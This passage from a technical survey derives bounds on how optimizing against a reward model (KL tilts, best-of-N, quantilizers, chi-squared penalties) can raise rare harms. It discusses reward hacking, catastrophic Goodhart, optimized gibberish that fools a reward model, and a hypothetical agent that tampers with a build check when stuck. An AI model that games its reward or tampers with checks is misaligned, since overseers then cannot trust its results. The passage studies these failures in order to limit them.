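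The study could not have reliably observed such a harm. Its evaluation pools contain about 1.05 million responses in total, so a behavior that occurs in one in a million of the base's outputs has a 35% chance of being absent from them. The study also used a model's score as the true objective, and it leaves tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, try to limit the damage from a bad judge by calibrating how much weight it gets. They sample in proportion to $\pi_0(y)^{\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\alpha$ sets the base policy's influence, and choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ using a small set of examples with known answers.

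Their first experiment used multiple-choice science questions with images. The base was LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, and an artificial judge rewarded the wrong answer at a chosen rate. Each question had at most five answers, so the researchers could sample the distribution exactly. They calibrated on 200 questions and tested on 4,041. The base alone was right 63.4% of the time, or 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. Following the judge alone was only as accurate as the judge. With calibrated weights, accuracy fell to about the base's level as the judge got worse. When the judge was right less than 40% of the time, calibration could make the judge's weight negative, because the answer it scored highest was then more likely to be wrong.

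An exact sampler with $\alpha$ below 1 does not satisfy the odds bound for the original objective, because it raises the probability of answers that are rare under the base. Suppose one answer has a base probability of one in a million and the only alternative has the rest. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the rare answer's probability rises to about one in a thousand before the judge has any influence. When the judge was accurate, the best $\alpha$ was close to zero, where the system almost ignores how unlikely an answer was under the base.

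The second experiment keeps the factor of $N$ because it selects from ordinary base samples. One of four small language models generated up to 200 answers to each grade-school maths problem, and all four models scored them by average log-likelihood per token. The researchers calibrated the four weights on 200 problems and tested on 1,119. The table shows accuracy averaged over pool sizes from 20 to 200.

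| Base model | Single draw | Best-of-$N$ | Calibrated, soft choice | Calibrated, top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

The best-of-$N$ column shows the best of several uncalibrated scoring rules. Calibration improved accuracy over that baseline by up to 3.4 percentage points for the three weaker base models, but not for Phi-3.5-mini. The base model mattered more than the selection method, since a single draw from Phi-3.5-mini was more accurate than any selection among the other models' answers.

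Log-likelihoods have no lower limit, and some calibrated weights were above 30, so $e^a$ gives no useful guarantee here. The number of candidates still limits the risk. With 200 answers per problem, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm can rise to at most 0.02%, whatever the weights, even if they are badly calibrated. Wang and colleagues did not measure harm, and they list safety among the objectives that future work should test.

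## Objectives without an upper limit

The best-of-$N$ cap holds for any scores, but the tilt's cap of $e^a$ requires the objective to have a finite range, which many don't. Mroueh notes that most reward models end in a linear layer that outputs a single number, so their scores are unbounded. The density ratio $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ then has no maximum. Developers can still bound harm if very high scores are rare enough under the base policy.

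### A bound from the tail of the objective

The earlier bound from Hölder's inequality, $q \le (p\,e^{D_\alpha})^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$, does not need a maximum score. For a tilt, $D_\alpha = [K(\alpha/\beta) - \alpha K(1/\beta)]/(\alpha-1)$, where $K(t) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{tr}]$, so $D_\alpha$ is finite only if the normalizer is still finite at the lower temperature $\beta/\alpha$. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) gives a short proof of the bound, which holds for any policy. For example, if the order-2 divergence is 0.5 nats, a harm with probability one in a million under $\pi_0$ has probability at most 0.13% under the new policy, even if that policy is not a tilt.

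The order $\alpha$ is a free choice. Moving it towards 1 shrinks the divergence but also shrinks the power of $p$, so the best value usually lies in between. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, found the best order, starting from a variational formula in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013). For a tilt their answer has a simple form, because raising the density ratios to the power $\alpha$ and rescaling gives the tilt at temperature $\beta/\alpha$. The best $\alpha$ is the one at which this colder tilt is exactly $\log(1/p)$ nats from the base, and the bound is then

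$$q \;\le\; \exp\!\big(-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_{\beta/\alpha} \parallel \pi^*_{\beta})\big).$$

If the actual tilt is more than $\log(1/p)$ nats from the base, the bound is 100%. Letting $\alpha$ go to infinity recovers the density-ratio cap. Dupuis and colleagues define Rényi divergence with an extra factor of $1/\alpha$, so their formulas need converting before use here.

Suppose the scores are normally distributed under the base, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $D_\alpha = \alpha\delta$, where $\delta = \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ is the tilt's KL divergence. The best order is $\sqrt{\log(1/p)/\delta}$, which gives

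$$q \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-\big(\sqrt{\log(1/p)} - \sqrt{\delta}\big)^2\Big).$$

For $p = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the order is 5.3 and the bound is 116 in a million.

The worst event with base probability $p$ consists of the top-scoring outputs, because density ratios rise with the score. If scores are normally distributed and $p$ is one in a million, these outputs start 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. Tilting shifts the whole distribution up by $\sigma^2/\beta$, which is one standard deviation when $\delta = 0.5$, and leaves its width unchanged. The harmful outputs then start 3.75 standard deviations above the new mean, so the exact worst-case probability is 87 in a million. The Hölder bound is about a third too high. It would be exact only if the density ratio were constant on the harmful outputs and zero everywhere else.

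Scores need not be exactly normal for this to work. If they are sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma^2$, that definition limits $K(\alpha/\beta)$ from above and Jensen's inequality limits $K(1/\beta)$ from below. Choosing the best $\alpha$ gives

$$q \;\le\; p\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{2\log(1/p)}\Big).$$

The exponential factor replaces $e^a$. At $\sigma = \beta$, it is 192 for a one-in-a-million harm, and it grows slowly as the harm becomes rarer.

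### How protection weakens as tails thicken

If the scores have an exponential tail, the share of base outputs that score more than $x$ above some minimum is $e^{-x/s}$. The tilted scores are also exponential but decay more slowly, and the top-scoring outputs with base probability $p$ get probability $p^b$, where $b = 1 - s/\beta$. The tilt's KL divergence is $\log b + 1/b - 1$. It equals 0.5 when $b = 0.424$, which corresponds to a temperature of $\beta = 1.74s$. At that temperature, a harm with base probability one in a million can reach a probability of 0.29%.

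The table compares policies whose KL from the base is at most 0.5 nats. All figures are harmful outputs per million.

| Policy | Hölder bound, $p = 10^{-6}$ | Exact worst case, $p = 10^{-6}$ | Exact worst case, $p = 10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, bounded objective with $a = 2$ | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.0074 |
| Tilt, Gaussian objective | 116 | 87 | 0.29 |
| Tilt, objective with exponential tail | 11,000 | 2,900 | 150 |
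| Arbitrary policy | – | 51,000 | 31,000 |

For the bounded objective, the Hölder bound is tightest at infinite order, where it becomes the density-ratio cap. The earlier figure of 0.012% comes from the simpler limit $\alpha a^2/8$ on the divergence.

Harm grows more when the top-scoring outputs score further above the rest, relative to the temperature. With $a = 2$, this gap is at most 2 temperatures. The top millionth of outputs starts 4.75 temperatures above the mean for the Gaussian objective and 8.0 above the minimum for the exponential one. The worst policy in the KL ball corresponds to a gap of 10.9 temperatures.

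The distance also depends on $p$. It has a fixed limit for a bounded objective, grows like $\sqrt{\log(1/p)}$ for a Gaussian one and grows in proportion to $\log(1/p)$ for one with an exponential tail. Making the base policy a thousand times safer therefore lowers the worst case by a factor of 1,000 for the bounded objective, 300 for the Gaussian and 19 for the exponential tail, compared with 1.6 for an arbitrary policy. An upper limit on the objective is enough only if the objective's range is small compared with the temperature, since the worst policy in the KL ball is itself a tilt of an objective with only two values.

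Expected losses grow even faster. In the earlier example, the clinician's losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5 and a mean of 1.2 minutes. If the notes with the largest losses also get the highest scores, the bounded objective can raise the mean to 3.05 minutes, and the Gaussian one raises it to 7.6. Under the exponential-tailed objective, the tail exponent of the losses falls to $1.5 \times 0.424 = 0.64$, which makes the mean infinite.

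An exponential tail also makes the result very sensitive to the temperature. Lowering it from $1.74s$ to $1.1s$ raises the KL to 7.6 nats and the worst case to 28%. At temperatures of $s$ or below, the tilt does not exist because the normalizer is infinite.

### Estimating the tail

Developers would have to learn the shape of the tail from samples, and a sample of ordinary size does not reach far enough into it. In the Gaussian example, outputs about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean dominate $K(\alpha/\beta)$ at the best order, but only one output in 14 million scores that high. The best of 10,000 base outputs would typically score just under four standard deviations above the mean. Replacing $K$ with its average over such a sample and minimizing over $\alpha$ would give a bound of just under 30 in a million, about a third of the true worst case. This error understates the risk, unlike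 an underestimate of $Z$ when the maximum score is known.

The alternative is to assume a shape for the upper tail and fit it. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) collected reward distributions for various prompts and models and found that their upper tails matched a truncated Gaussian, even where the main body was skewed. *Best-of-Tails* applies the Hill estimator, a standard method for measuring power-law tails, to the gap between each score and the maximum. The estimator uses only the largest observations, and the paper explains that using few of them makes the estimate noisy, while using many brings in outputs from the body of the distribution, where the power law does not hold. Neither method can check the assumed shape beyond the largest sampled score.

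A single fitted tail can also hide differences between good and bad outputs. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that correct answers scored higher on average, but that incorrect answers had more widely spread scores for most of the reward models it tested. Suppose correct and incorrect answers are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1.5 for incorrect ones. A tilt at temperature 1 lowers the share of incorrect answers from 50% to 41%. Below a temperature of 0.625, incorrect answers become the majority, and at 0.25 they make up more than 99% of answers.

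*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves a matching result for best-of-$N$ with right-or-wrong answers. If the scores of incorrect answers have the heavier tail, the selected answer is almost always wrong once $N$ is large enough, even if correct answers score higher in the bulk of the distribution.

### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its upper tail falls more slowly than every exponential. For such scores, $Z$ is infinite at every temperature, so the KL-penalized problem has no solution. If the objective is capped at a level $m$, the best penalized value is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\min(r,m)/\beta}]$, which grows without limit as $m$ rises. The tilted policy that attains this value scores at least as well on the uncapped objective, so the original penalized score has no upper bound.

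Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that such scores do not even require a noticeable KL divergence. Their construction has three steps:

1. Choose a high threshold $t$ and a constant $c$.
2. Raise the total probability of outputs scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping their relative frequencies.
3. Scale down all other outputs to compensate.

The average reward rises by about $c$ or more, because outputs with reward above $t$ now appear with probability $c/t$. The KL is at most about $(c/t)\log(1/\pi_0(r>t))$. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL goes to zero as $t$ rises.

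Suppose the share of base outputs scoring above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, so that the mean is 1.5, and let $c = 100$. The construction raises the mean to about 151 at every threshold below:

| Threshold | Share of outputs above it, before | After | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $10^{-12}$ | 1% | 0.22 |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-18}$ | 0.01% | 0.0031 |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-24}$ | 0.0001% | 0.00004 |

If $c$ grows slowly with $t$, the average reward goes to infinity while the KL divergence still goes to zero. The paper proves that the construction also works for language models, where each token fully determines the next state and the reward depends only on the finished text.

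The KL bound on the probability of harm still applies to these policies. At 0.0031 nats, a harm with a base probability of one in a million can reach a probability of at most 0.058%. But the KL divergence no longer limits the average reward, or the average harm when the size of the harm is heavy-tailed. If the reward is true utility plus an error, and utility has light tails, then average utility stays near its base level as the KL divergence approaches zero, however high the average reward is. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

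Kwa and colleagues do not prove that training finds these particular policies. The tilts of the cut-off objectives also reach unlimited penalized scores, but their KL grows and, for the power-law tail above, they put nearly all their probability on extreme outputs. The penalized score alone gives no reason to expect one kind of policy over the other, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow. This would be worse for a rare harm, because the KL bound would then also allow the harm a higher probability.

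Selection from a fixed number of samples avoids the infinite average. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that if the tail falls like $e^{-x^\theta}$, the average reward of best-of-$N$ grows at most in proportion to $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$. However, heavy-tailed errors can still prevent selection from raising average utility. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a system that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average utility returns to its base level as the threshold rises, because extreme scores are then almost always due to extreme errors.

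### Light tails are not enough

The paper's positive theorem says that if utility and error are both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as the temperature falls to zero. The discussion adds that utility and error must be independent. With independence the result follows in one line, because

$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta},$$

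where $V$ is utility and $X$ is the error. Tilting by the reward therefore tilts utility exactly as if there were no error. The theorem also needs lighter tails than the paper's definition requires. An exponential tail counts as light there, but its tilt stops existing once the temperature is too low.

Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice, and they give an example in which a weaker condition, that the error averages zero at every level of utility, is not enough. Utility is standard normal, and the error has variance 4 when utility lies between $-1$ and 1 and is zero otherwise. Outputs with extremely high scores then almost all come from the middle range. The paper gives the limit of average utility as 0, but it is 1, because higher utility within that range still makes a high score more likely. In either case, average utility levels off as selection increases.

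They use this dependence to explain why earlier experiments found that optimizing a reward model eventually lowered true quality, even though reward models look light-tailed. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, their forum version of the work, one reader expected both error and utility to be extremely heavy-tailed and concluded that without independence one can predict almost nothing about the outcome. That is true of average utility, but the harm bounds above don't assume independence, because they already allow the error to favour the harmful outputs.

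The theory of how fast a learner approaches the tilted policy has a similar gap. Hong and colleagues prove regret bounds that assume light-tailed noise, and leave heavy tails to future work.

### Tests on reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, but Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution. They then used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama-7B-chat. These scores looked approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side. The second test is more relevant to a tilt because a language model is a much more realistic base than random tokens, but 16,000 samples are too few to show how the scores of one-in-a-million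 sequences are distributed.

To examine more extreme scores, the paper reports a 1,000-step search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence scored 2.24 and had a log-probability of about $-1{,}340$ under the language model. The paper then considers a policy that returns this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matches the base policy.

The paper's printed calculation has two errors. First, it puts a minus sign before 1339.70, which would make the KL negative. The correct expression is $0.01 \times (\log 0.01 + 1339.70)$, or about 13.35 nats, which agrees with the paper's final figure. Second, it gives the reward gain as $0.01 \times (2.2377 - 0.3329) = 0.0257$, but that product is 0.0190. The printed result fits a base mean of $-0.3329$, so the paper probably dropped a minus sign.

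Neither slip affects the conclusion that the policy gains almost nothing despite its large KL. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could always return an output that scores in the top 1 in 630,000 of the base's outputs.

A stronger search later found far more extreme scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to train a language model to get higher scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model. A fixed mapping scrambled the tokens before scoring, so the reward model received gibberish.

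| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 |
| Reference answers by GPT-5 | 17.5 |
| Optimized gibberish, first mapping | 33.6 |
| Optimized gibberish, second mapping | 43.8 |

With the second mapping, all 800 responses outscored the reference answer to the same prompt. Random tokens scored badly, so unfamiliar text alone does not explain the high scores.

The probability of gibberish under a tilted policy depends on its base probability as well as its score, so these scores alone do not establish that the tail is heavy under a realistic base. The highest-scoring gibberish scores about 26 points more than a good answer. At a temperature of 0.5, that adds 53 to the logarithm of its weight, far too little to offset a log-probability like the $-1{,}340$ of Starling's best sequence. At a temperature of 0.005, it would add about 5,260, and even a single such string could receive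 most of the probability in the tilted distribution.

Kwa and colleagues note that a model with a finite context window has only finitely many possible inputs, so its scores must have a maximum. This maximum offers little help, because the averages in the table already span 47 points, which makes the range-to-temperature ratio at least 94 at a temperature of 0.5. Reducing the ratio to 2 would take a temperature of 23.6 or more. At 23.6, the 21-point gap between a GPT-5 answer and random tokens would change their relative odds by a factor of only 2.4, so the tilt would barely distinguish them.

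Common open reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so Zhang, Li and colleagues deliberately made the reward tails heavier. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO against a small reward model and monitored quality with a stronger one. To make the tails heavier without changing the ranking of outputs, they raised the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign.

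The two reward models stayed closer together with the original scores. With the transformed scores and a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising as divergence increased, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Penalties based on Rényi divergences of orders 2 to 10 largely prevented the collapse. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the scores produced the same pattern.

The power transform changes the shape of the tail and also widens the range of rewards. At the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256, so a penalty with a fixed coefficient of 1 becomes much weaker relative to the largest rewards. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a heavy tail from that of a larger range.

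Another experiment used the gibberish attack as the source of extreme scores. With a KL penalty, the attacked reward model's score again kept rising while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the separate model's score levelled off instead. Both experiments used another reward model to measure quality, and neither measured the rate of a rare harm.

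### Clipping and reshaping the objective

The simplest remedy is to give the objective an upper limit. It does not need a lower one. By Jensen's inequality, $Z$ is at least $e^{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]/\beta}$, so

$$\max_y w(y) \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\max} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\beta}\Big).$$

Clipping only from above therefore restores a finite cap while leaving the objective free to penalize bad outputs as heavily as it likes.

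Clipping the score has little downside when scores are Gaussian. The next table shows the effect of clipping at different heights above the base mean, with a temperature of one standard deviation, as in the comparison above.

| Clip level (standard deviations) | Worst case per million, $p = 10^{-6}$ | Share of the average gain in the original score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 66% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 89% |
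| 3 | 12 | 98% |
| No clipping | 87 | 100% |

Clipping at two standard deviations cuts the worst case 18-fold and keeps most of the gain. In a sample of 10,000 base outputs, about 230 score above that level, which is enough to set it. The resulting cap depends on the clip level and $Z$, which developers can measure, so a heavier tail than expected beyond the clip level cannot invalidate the cap.

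Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of transforming rewards. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO at a KL coefficient of 0.005. Their own method subtracts a reference reply's score from the score of the reply being rated, then applies the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps every number to between 0 and 1. They averaged the result over ten reference replies. The last column shows how often a separate judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, after correcting for length.

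| Reward used in training | Limits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | None | 0.1% |
| Standardized score | None | 0.03% |
| Clipped to the running mean ± one standard deviation | Move during training | 0.0% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | Upper limit only | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from reference replies | 0 to 1 | 70.8% |

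The clipped reward was bounded at every step but still failed completely, probably because its limits rose with the policy's scores, so the policy never reached a lasting ceiling. A moving limit also rules out a harm bound based on a single objective. When Fu and colleagues imposed fixed ceilings on the score, lower ceilings reduced reward hacking, as did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1.

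The sigmoid reward also prevented the collapse of larger Gemma and Llama models in later PPO runs. On Qwen3-4B-Base, ordinary training did not collapse, and the sigmoid reward's advantage was less clear. Two authors judged 200 pairs of answers from one sigmoid run and preferred the trained model's answer 70.0% and 71.5% of the time. According to the paper, shaping does little to improve a run's best checkpoint and mainly makes it less important to stop training at exactly the right time.

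Stable training does not guarantee low harm. With a reward between 0 and 1 and a coefficient of 0.005, $a$ is 200, and $e^a$ is about $10^{87}$. Lowering $a$ to 2 would require a coefficient of 0.5, which is a hundred times larger.

The sigmoid also flattens at the top, which can help limit harm because many good replies get nearly the same score. If 1% of base outputs scored above 0.99, the earlier cap for graded rewards would be at most $e^{0.01/0.005}/0.01$, or 739, and an exact tilt would keep a one-in-a-million harm below 0.074%. Developers would have to measure that share for each kind of prompt.

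The sigmoid also flattens low scores, so it can nearly erase the difference between a bad reply and a much worse one, even when the reward model scored both correctly. A reply 5 points worse than the reference receives 0.0067, and one 50 points worse receives practically zero. At a temperature of 0.5, a tilt would lower the odds of the second reply relative to the first by only 1.3%. Clipping only from above would keep the full penalty, but the log-sigmoid, which is also bounded only from above, did worse than the plain sigmoid in experiments by Fu and colleagues.

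The limit must also apply to each output's score. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function to the *average* reward and then subtracts the KL divergence. When the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise the average arbitrarily high with almost no KL divergence, so near-optimal policies barely differ from the base policy except in rare, extreme outputs.

Even a correct limit on the objective can hide important differences between outcomes if large gains and losses are real. The paper's example is a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. Suppose a trade earns 1 with probability 99% and loses 1,000 otherwise, for an average loss of about 9. If profits are clipped to between $-1$ and 1, as is common for score changes in Atari games, the trade's average becomes a gain of 0.98. The clipped objective would therefore favour the trade over doing nothing,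 although the density-ratio cap would still limit how much more often a tilted agent made it.

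## Other selection rules and penalties that limit density ratios

A developer who cannot trust the range of the scores can use their ranking instead. A *quantilizer* ranks the base's outputs by score and samples from the top fraction $f$ in proportion to base probability. Outputs in that fraction become $1/f$ times as likely, except that ties at the threshold get a smaller ratio, and the rest never appear. The density ratio therefore never exceeds $1/f$, even if the scores are heavy-tailed. Sampling from the top 13.5% caps the ratio at 7.4, as in the running example.

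### Why quantilizers are optimal for a given cap

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as an alternative to AI agents that maximize expected utility, and proved three results about them:

1. For any non-negative cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/f$ times the base's.
2. No policy has a better cost guarantee than its own cap. If a policy makes some output $t$ times as likely, there is a cost function that makes its expected cost $t$ times the base's.
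3. Among all policies with a cap of at most $1/f$, the quantilizer has the highest expected objective.

The second result follows from assigning all the harm to the output with the largest density ratio. For the third, the expected objective is the base average of $w(y)\,r(y)$. If no ratio may exceed $1/f$, this average is largest when the highest-scoring outputs each get a ratio of $1/f$ until the new policy's total probability reaches 1.

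*New paper: "Quantilizers"*, an announcement by Taylor's then employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses the objection that an agent that settles for good-enough results might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would certainly produce them. A quantilizer builds one at most $1/f$ times as often as the base does. The announcement acknowledges that everything depends on the choice of base, and that quantilizers do badly in repeated games or when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

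A program can sample from a quantilizer by drawing base outputs until one scores above the threshold, which takes $1/f$ draws on average. Estimating the threshold adds some uncertainty to the cap. If a developer uses the 135th highest of 1,000 scores as the threshold, the 95% upper limit on the cap is about 8.5. The pool-based version by Sriraman and Block has an exact cap and needs no threshold.

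### Reward per nat and reward per unit of harm

Suppose the base's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. The table compares quantilizers with exponential tilts.

| Policy | Average objective | Density-ratio cap | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.657 | 2.31 | 0.152 |
| Quantilizer, top 43.2% | 0.784 | 2.31 | 0.839 |
| Tilt, $\beta = 0.161$ | 0.841 | 6.2 | 0.839 |

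At a cap of 2.31, the quantilizer gains almost twice as much over the base as the tilt. At a KL of 0.839 nats, the tilt has the higher average, but it can make a rare harm 6.2 times as common, compared with 2.31 times for the quantilizer. The tilt has the highest average of any policy at a given KL, while the quantilizer has the highest for a given worst-case increase in harm. A developer who cares mainly about rare harm should therefore prefer the quantilizer, unless users need some of the outputs below the threshold.

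Judging a quantilizer by its KL divergence alone overstates how harmful it could be. A quantilizer that caps the density ratio at 7.4 has a KL divergence of 2 nats, and an arbitrary policy at 2 nats could be harmful 17.9% of the time, but the cap limits the quantilizer's harm rate to 7.4 times that of the base policy.

### When quantilizing gives the best guarantee

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compares quantilizing with imitating the base and with maximizing the objective. True performance is the objective plus a hidden part that the objective omits. The only thing known about the hidden part, apart from its limits, is that its base average is at least $-k$. The best strategy depends on those limits:

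| Hidden part of performance | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit | A quantilizer |
| Has a lower limit but no upper limit | Imitation or maximization |
| Has no limits | Imitation |

If the upper limit is $c$, the quantilizer's true performance is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{k + (1-f)\,c}{f}.$$

The upper limit matters because a quantilizer discards low-scoring outputs. If some of those outputs have enormous hidden benefits, the benefits can offset great harm from high-scoring outputs in the base policy's average. The quantilizer would then keep the harm and lose the benefits. The same problem arose earlier with costs that can be negative.

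When the hidden part can only be harmful, $c$ is zero and the formula gives the best fraction. Suppose scores are uniform and the one-in-a-million harm is as bad as losing 10,000 points, so $k = 0.01$. The guarantee is $1 - f/2 - 0.01/f$, which is highest at $f = 14.1\%$, where it equals 0.859. The guarantee is 0.49 for imitation and 0.80 for the best tilt, which has a temperature of about 0.1. If $k$ is 0.5 or more, the best fraction is 100%, which is imitation.

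Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the objective differs from true performance.

| Task | Objective given to the agent | True performance | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Time and distance travelled before falling | Leaned forward and fell |
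| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between bumpers |

For each task, Carey ranked human demonstrations by the objective and trained a network to imitate the best ones. These quantilizers performed better than the maximizers in all three tasks. In Hopper, imitating the top 1% did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations, but larger fractions made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitating all the demonstrations.

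Only Video Pinball satisfied the assumption of an upper limit, so the theory does not explain where quantilizing succeeded. Carey had 380 demonstrations for that task, so the top 1% is about four games. A network trained on so few games may be far from the intended distribution.

### Quantilizing a sequence of decisions

An agent that quantilizes each decision separately can quickly lose its guarantee, because the caps on the density ratio multiply. With $f = 0.1$, the cap is 10 for one decision and ten billion for ten decisions.

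Kosoy, in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, limits how often the agent visits each state instead. Let $\xi(s)$ be the share of time, discounted towards the future, that the new policy spends in state $s$, and let $\xi_0(s)$ be the base policy's share. The method maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[R] - \eta\,\max_s \frac{\xi(s)}{\xi_0(s)},$$

where $R$ is the reward in each state and $\eta$ is the price of a higher cap. The largest ratio limits the growth of any non-negative cost that depends only on the states visited. Kosoy proves that a linear program finds the exact optimum in polynomial time. The program needs a complete description of the environment, with a finite list of states and actions, so it does not apply directly to language models.

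Capping visits would help in the earlier software-build task, where the KL-penalized agent both attempted more rewrites and tampered more when stuck. If no outcome may become more than 7.4 times as common, the best policy attempts a rewrite 7.4% of the time and tampers no more often than the base once it is stuck. Tampering rises to 7.4 in a million, compared with 42 in a million under the KL penalty. The agent passes honestly 6.7% of the time instead of 5.2%.

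### Chi-squared penalties

Developers who prefer a penalty to a ranking rule can use the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(w-1)^2]$, which grows faster than KL when density ratios are large. The policy that maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$ has density ratios

$$w(y) = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\nu}{\beta}\Big),$$

where the constant $\nu$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This follows from setting the derivative with respect to each density ratio to zero. The ratios now grow linearly with the score, not exponentially, and sufficiently low-scoring outputs disappear entirely.

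The cap is at most $1 + a$. The ratios average to one under the base, so the lowest-scoring output has a ratio of at most 1, and therefore $\nu \ge r_{\min} - \beta$. Substituting this into the formula for the highest-scoring output gives a ratio of at most $1 + (r_{\max} - r_{\min})/\beta$.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of the same form, up to a constant factor, for a penalty that adds KL to chi-squared. The optimum then satisfies $w + \log w = (r-\nu)/\beta$ for another constant $\nu$. By the same argument, its largest ratio satisfies $w + \log w \le 1 + a$, which is slightly tighter. The table gives upper limits on harmful outputs per million for a base rate of one in a million.

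| $a$ | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 21,600 | 11 | 8.8 |
| 25 | over 999,900 | 26 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 994 |

The same coefficient produces different amounts of optimization under different penalties. With a pass/fail reward, a base pass rate of 0.1% and a coefficient of 0.04, the KL tilt passes almost every time, while the chi-squared policy passes 2.6% of the time. The chi-squared penalty limits harm on such hard prompts by preventing most of the possible gain.

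For pass/fail rewards, the choice of penalty affects only the pass rate. Both penalties, and a quantilizer that breaks ties at random, preserve the relative frequencies among passing outputs and among failing ones, so any two of these policies with the same pass rate are identical. With graded scores, they differ. For the uniform scores above, a chi-squared policy with a cap of 2.31 has a mean score of 0.712, between those of the tilt and the quantilizer. At $\beta = 0.5$, the chi-squared policy's density ratio is $2r$, the same as for best-of-2 sampling.

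### Imperfect training under a chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared penalty also limits the damage from imperfect optimization. The penalized score is a quadratic function of the density ratios, so a policy that falls short of the maximum by $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(w-w^*)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{\beta},$$

where $w^*$ is the optimal policy's density ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the harm probability then differs from the optimum's by at most

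$$\sqrt{\frac{2p\,\varepsilon}{\beta}}.$$

In the running example, a gap of 0.01 adds at most 0.02% to the probability of harm, compared with a worst case of 0.38% under the KL penalty. At a temperature of 0.001, the same gap adds at most 0.45%, but under a KL penalty it could make the harm 85% likely, even with a base pass rate of 20%.

Because the bound contains $\sqrt{p}$, making the base 100 times safer now also divides the bound on added harm by ten. But keeping total harm within twice the exact policy's limit of three in a million still requires a gap of about two millionths, which is no easier to measure than before.

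A developer who has measured only the chi-squared divergence can use the bound

$$q \;\le\; p + \sqrt{p(1-p)\,\chi^2}.$$

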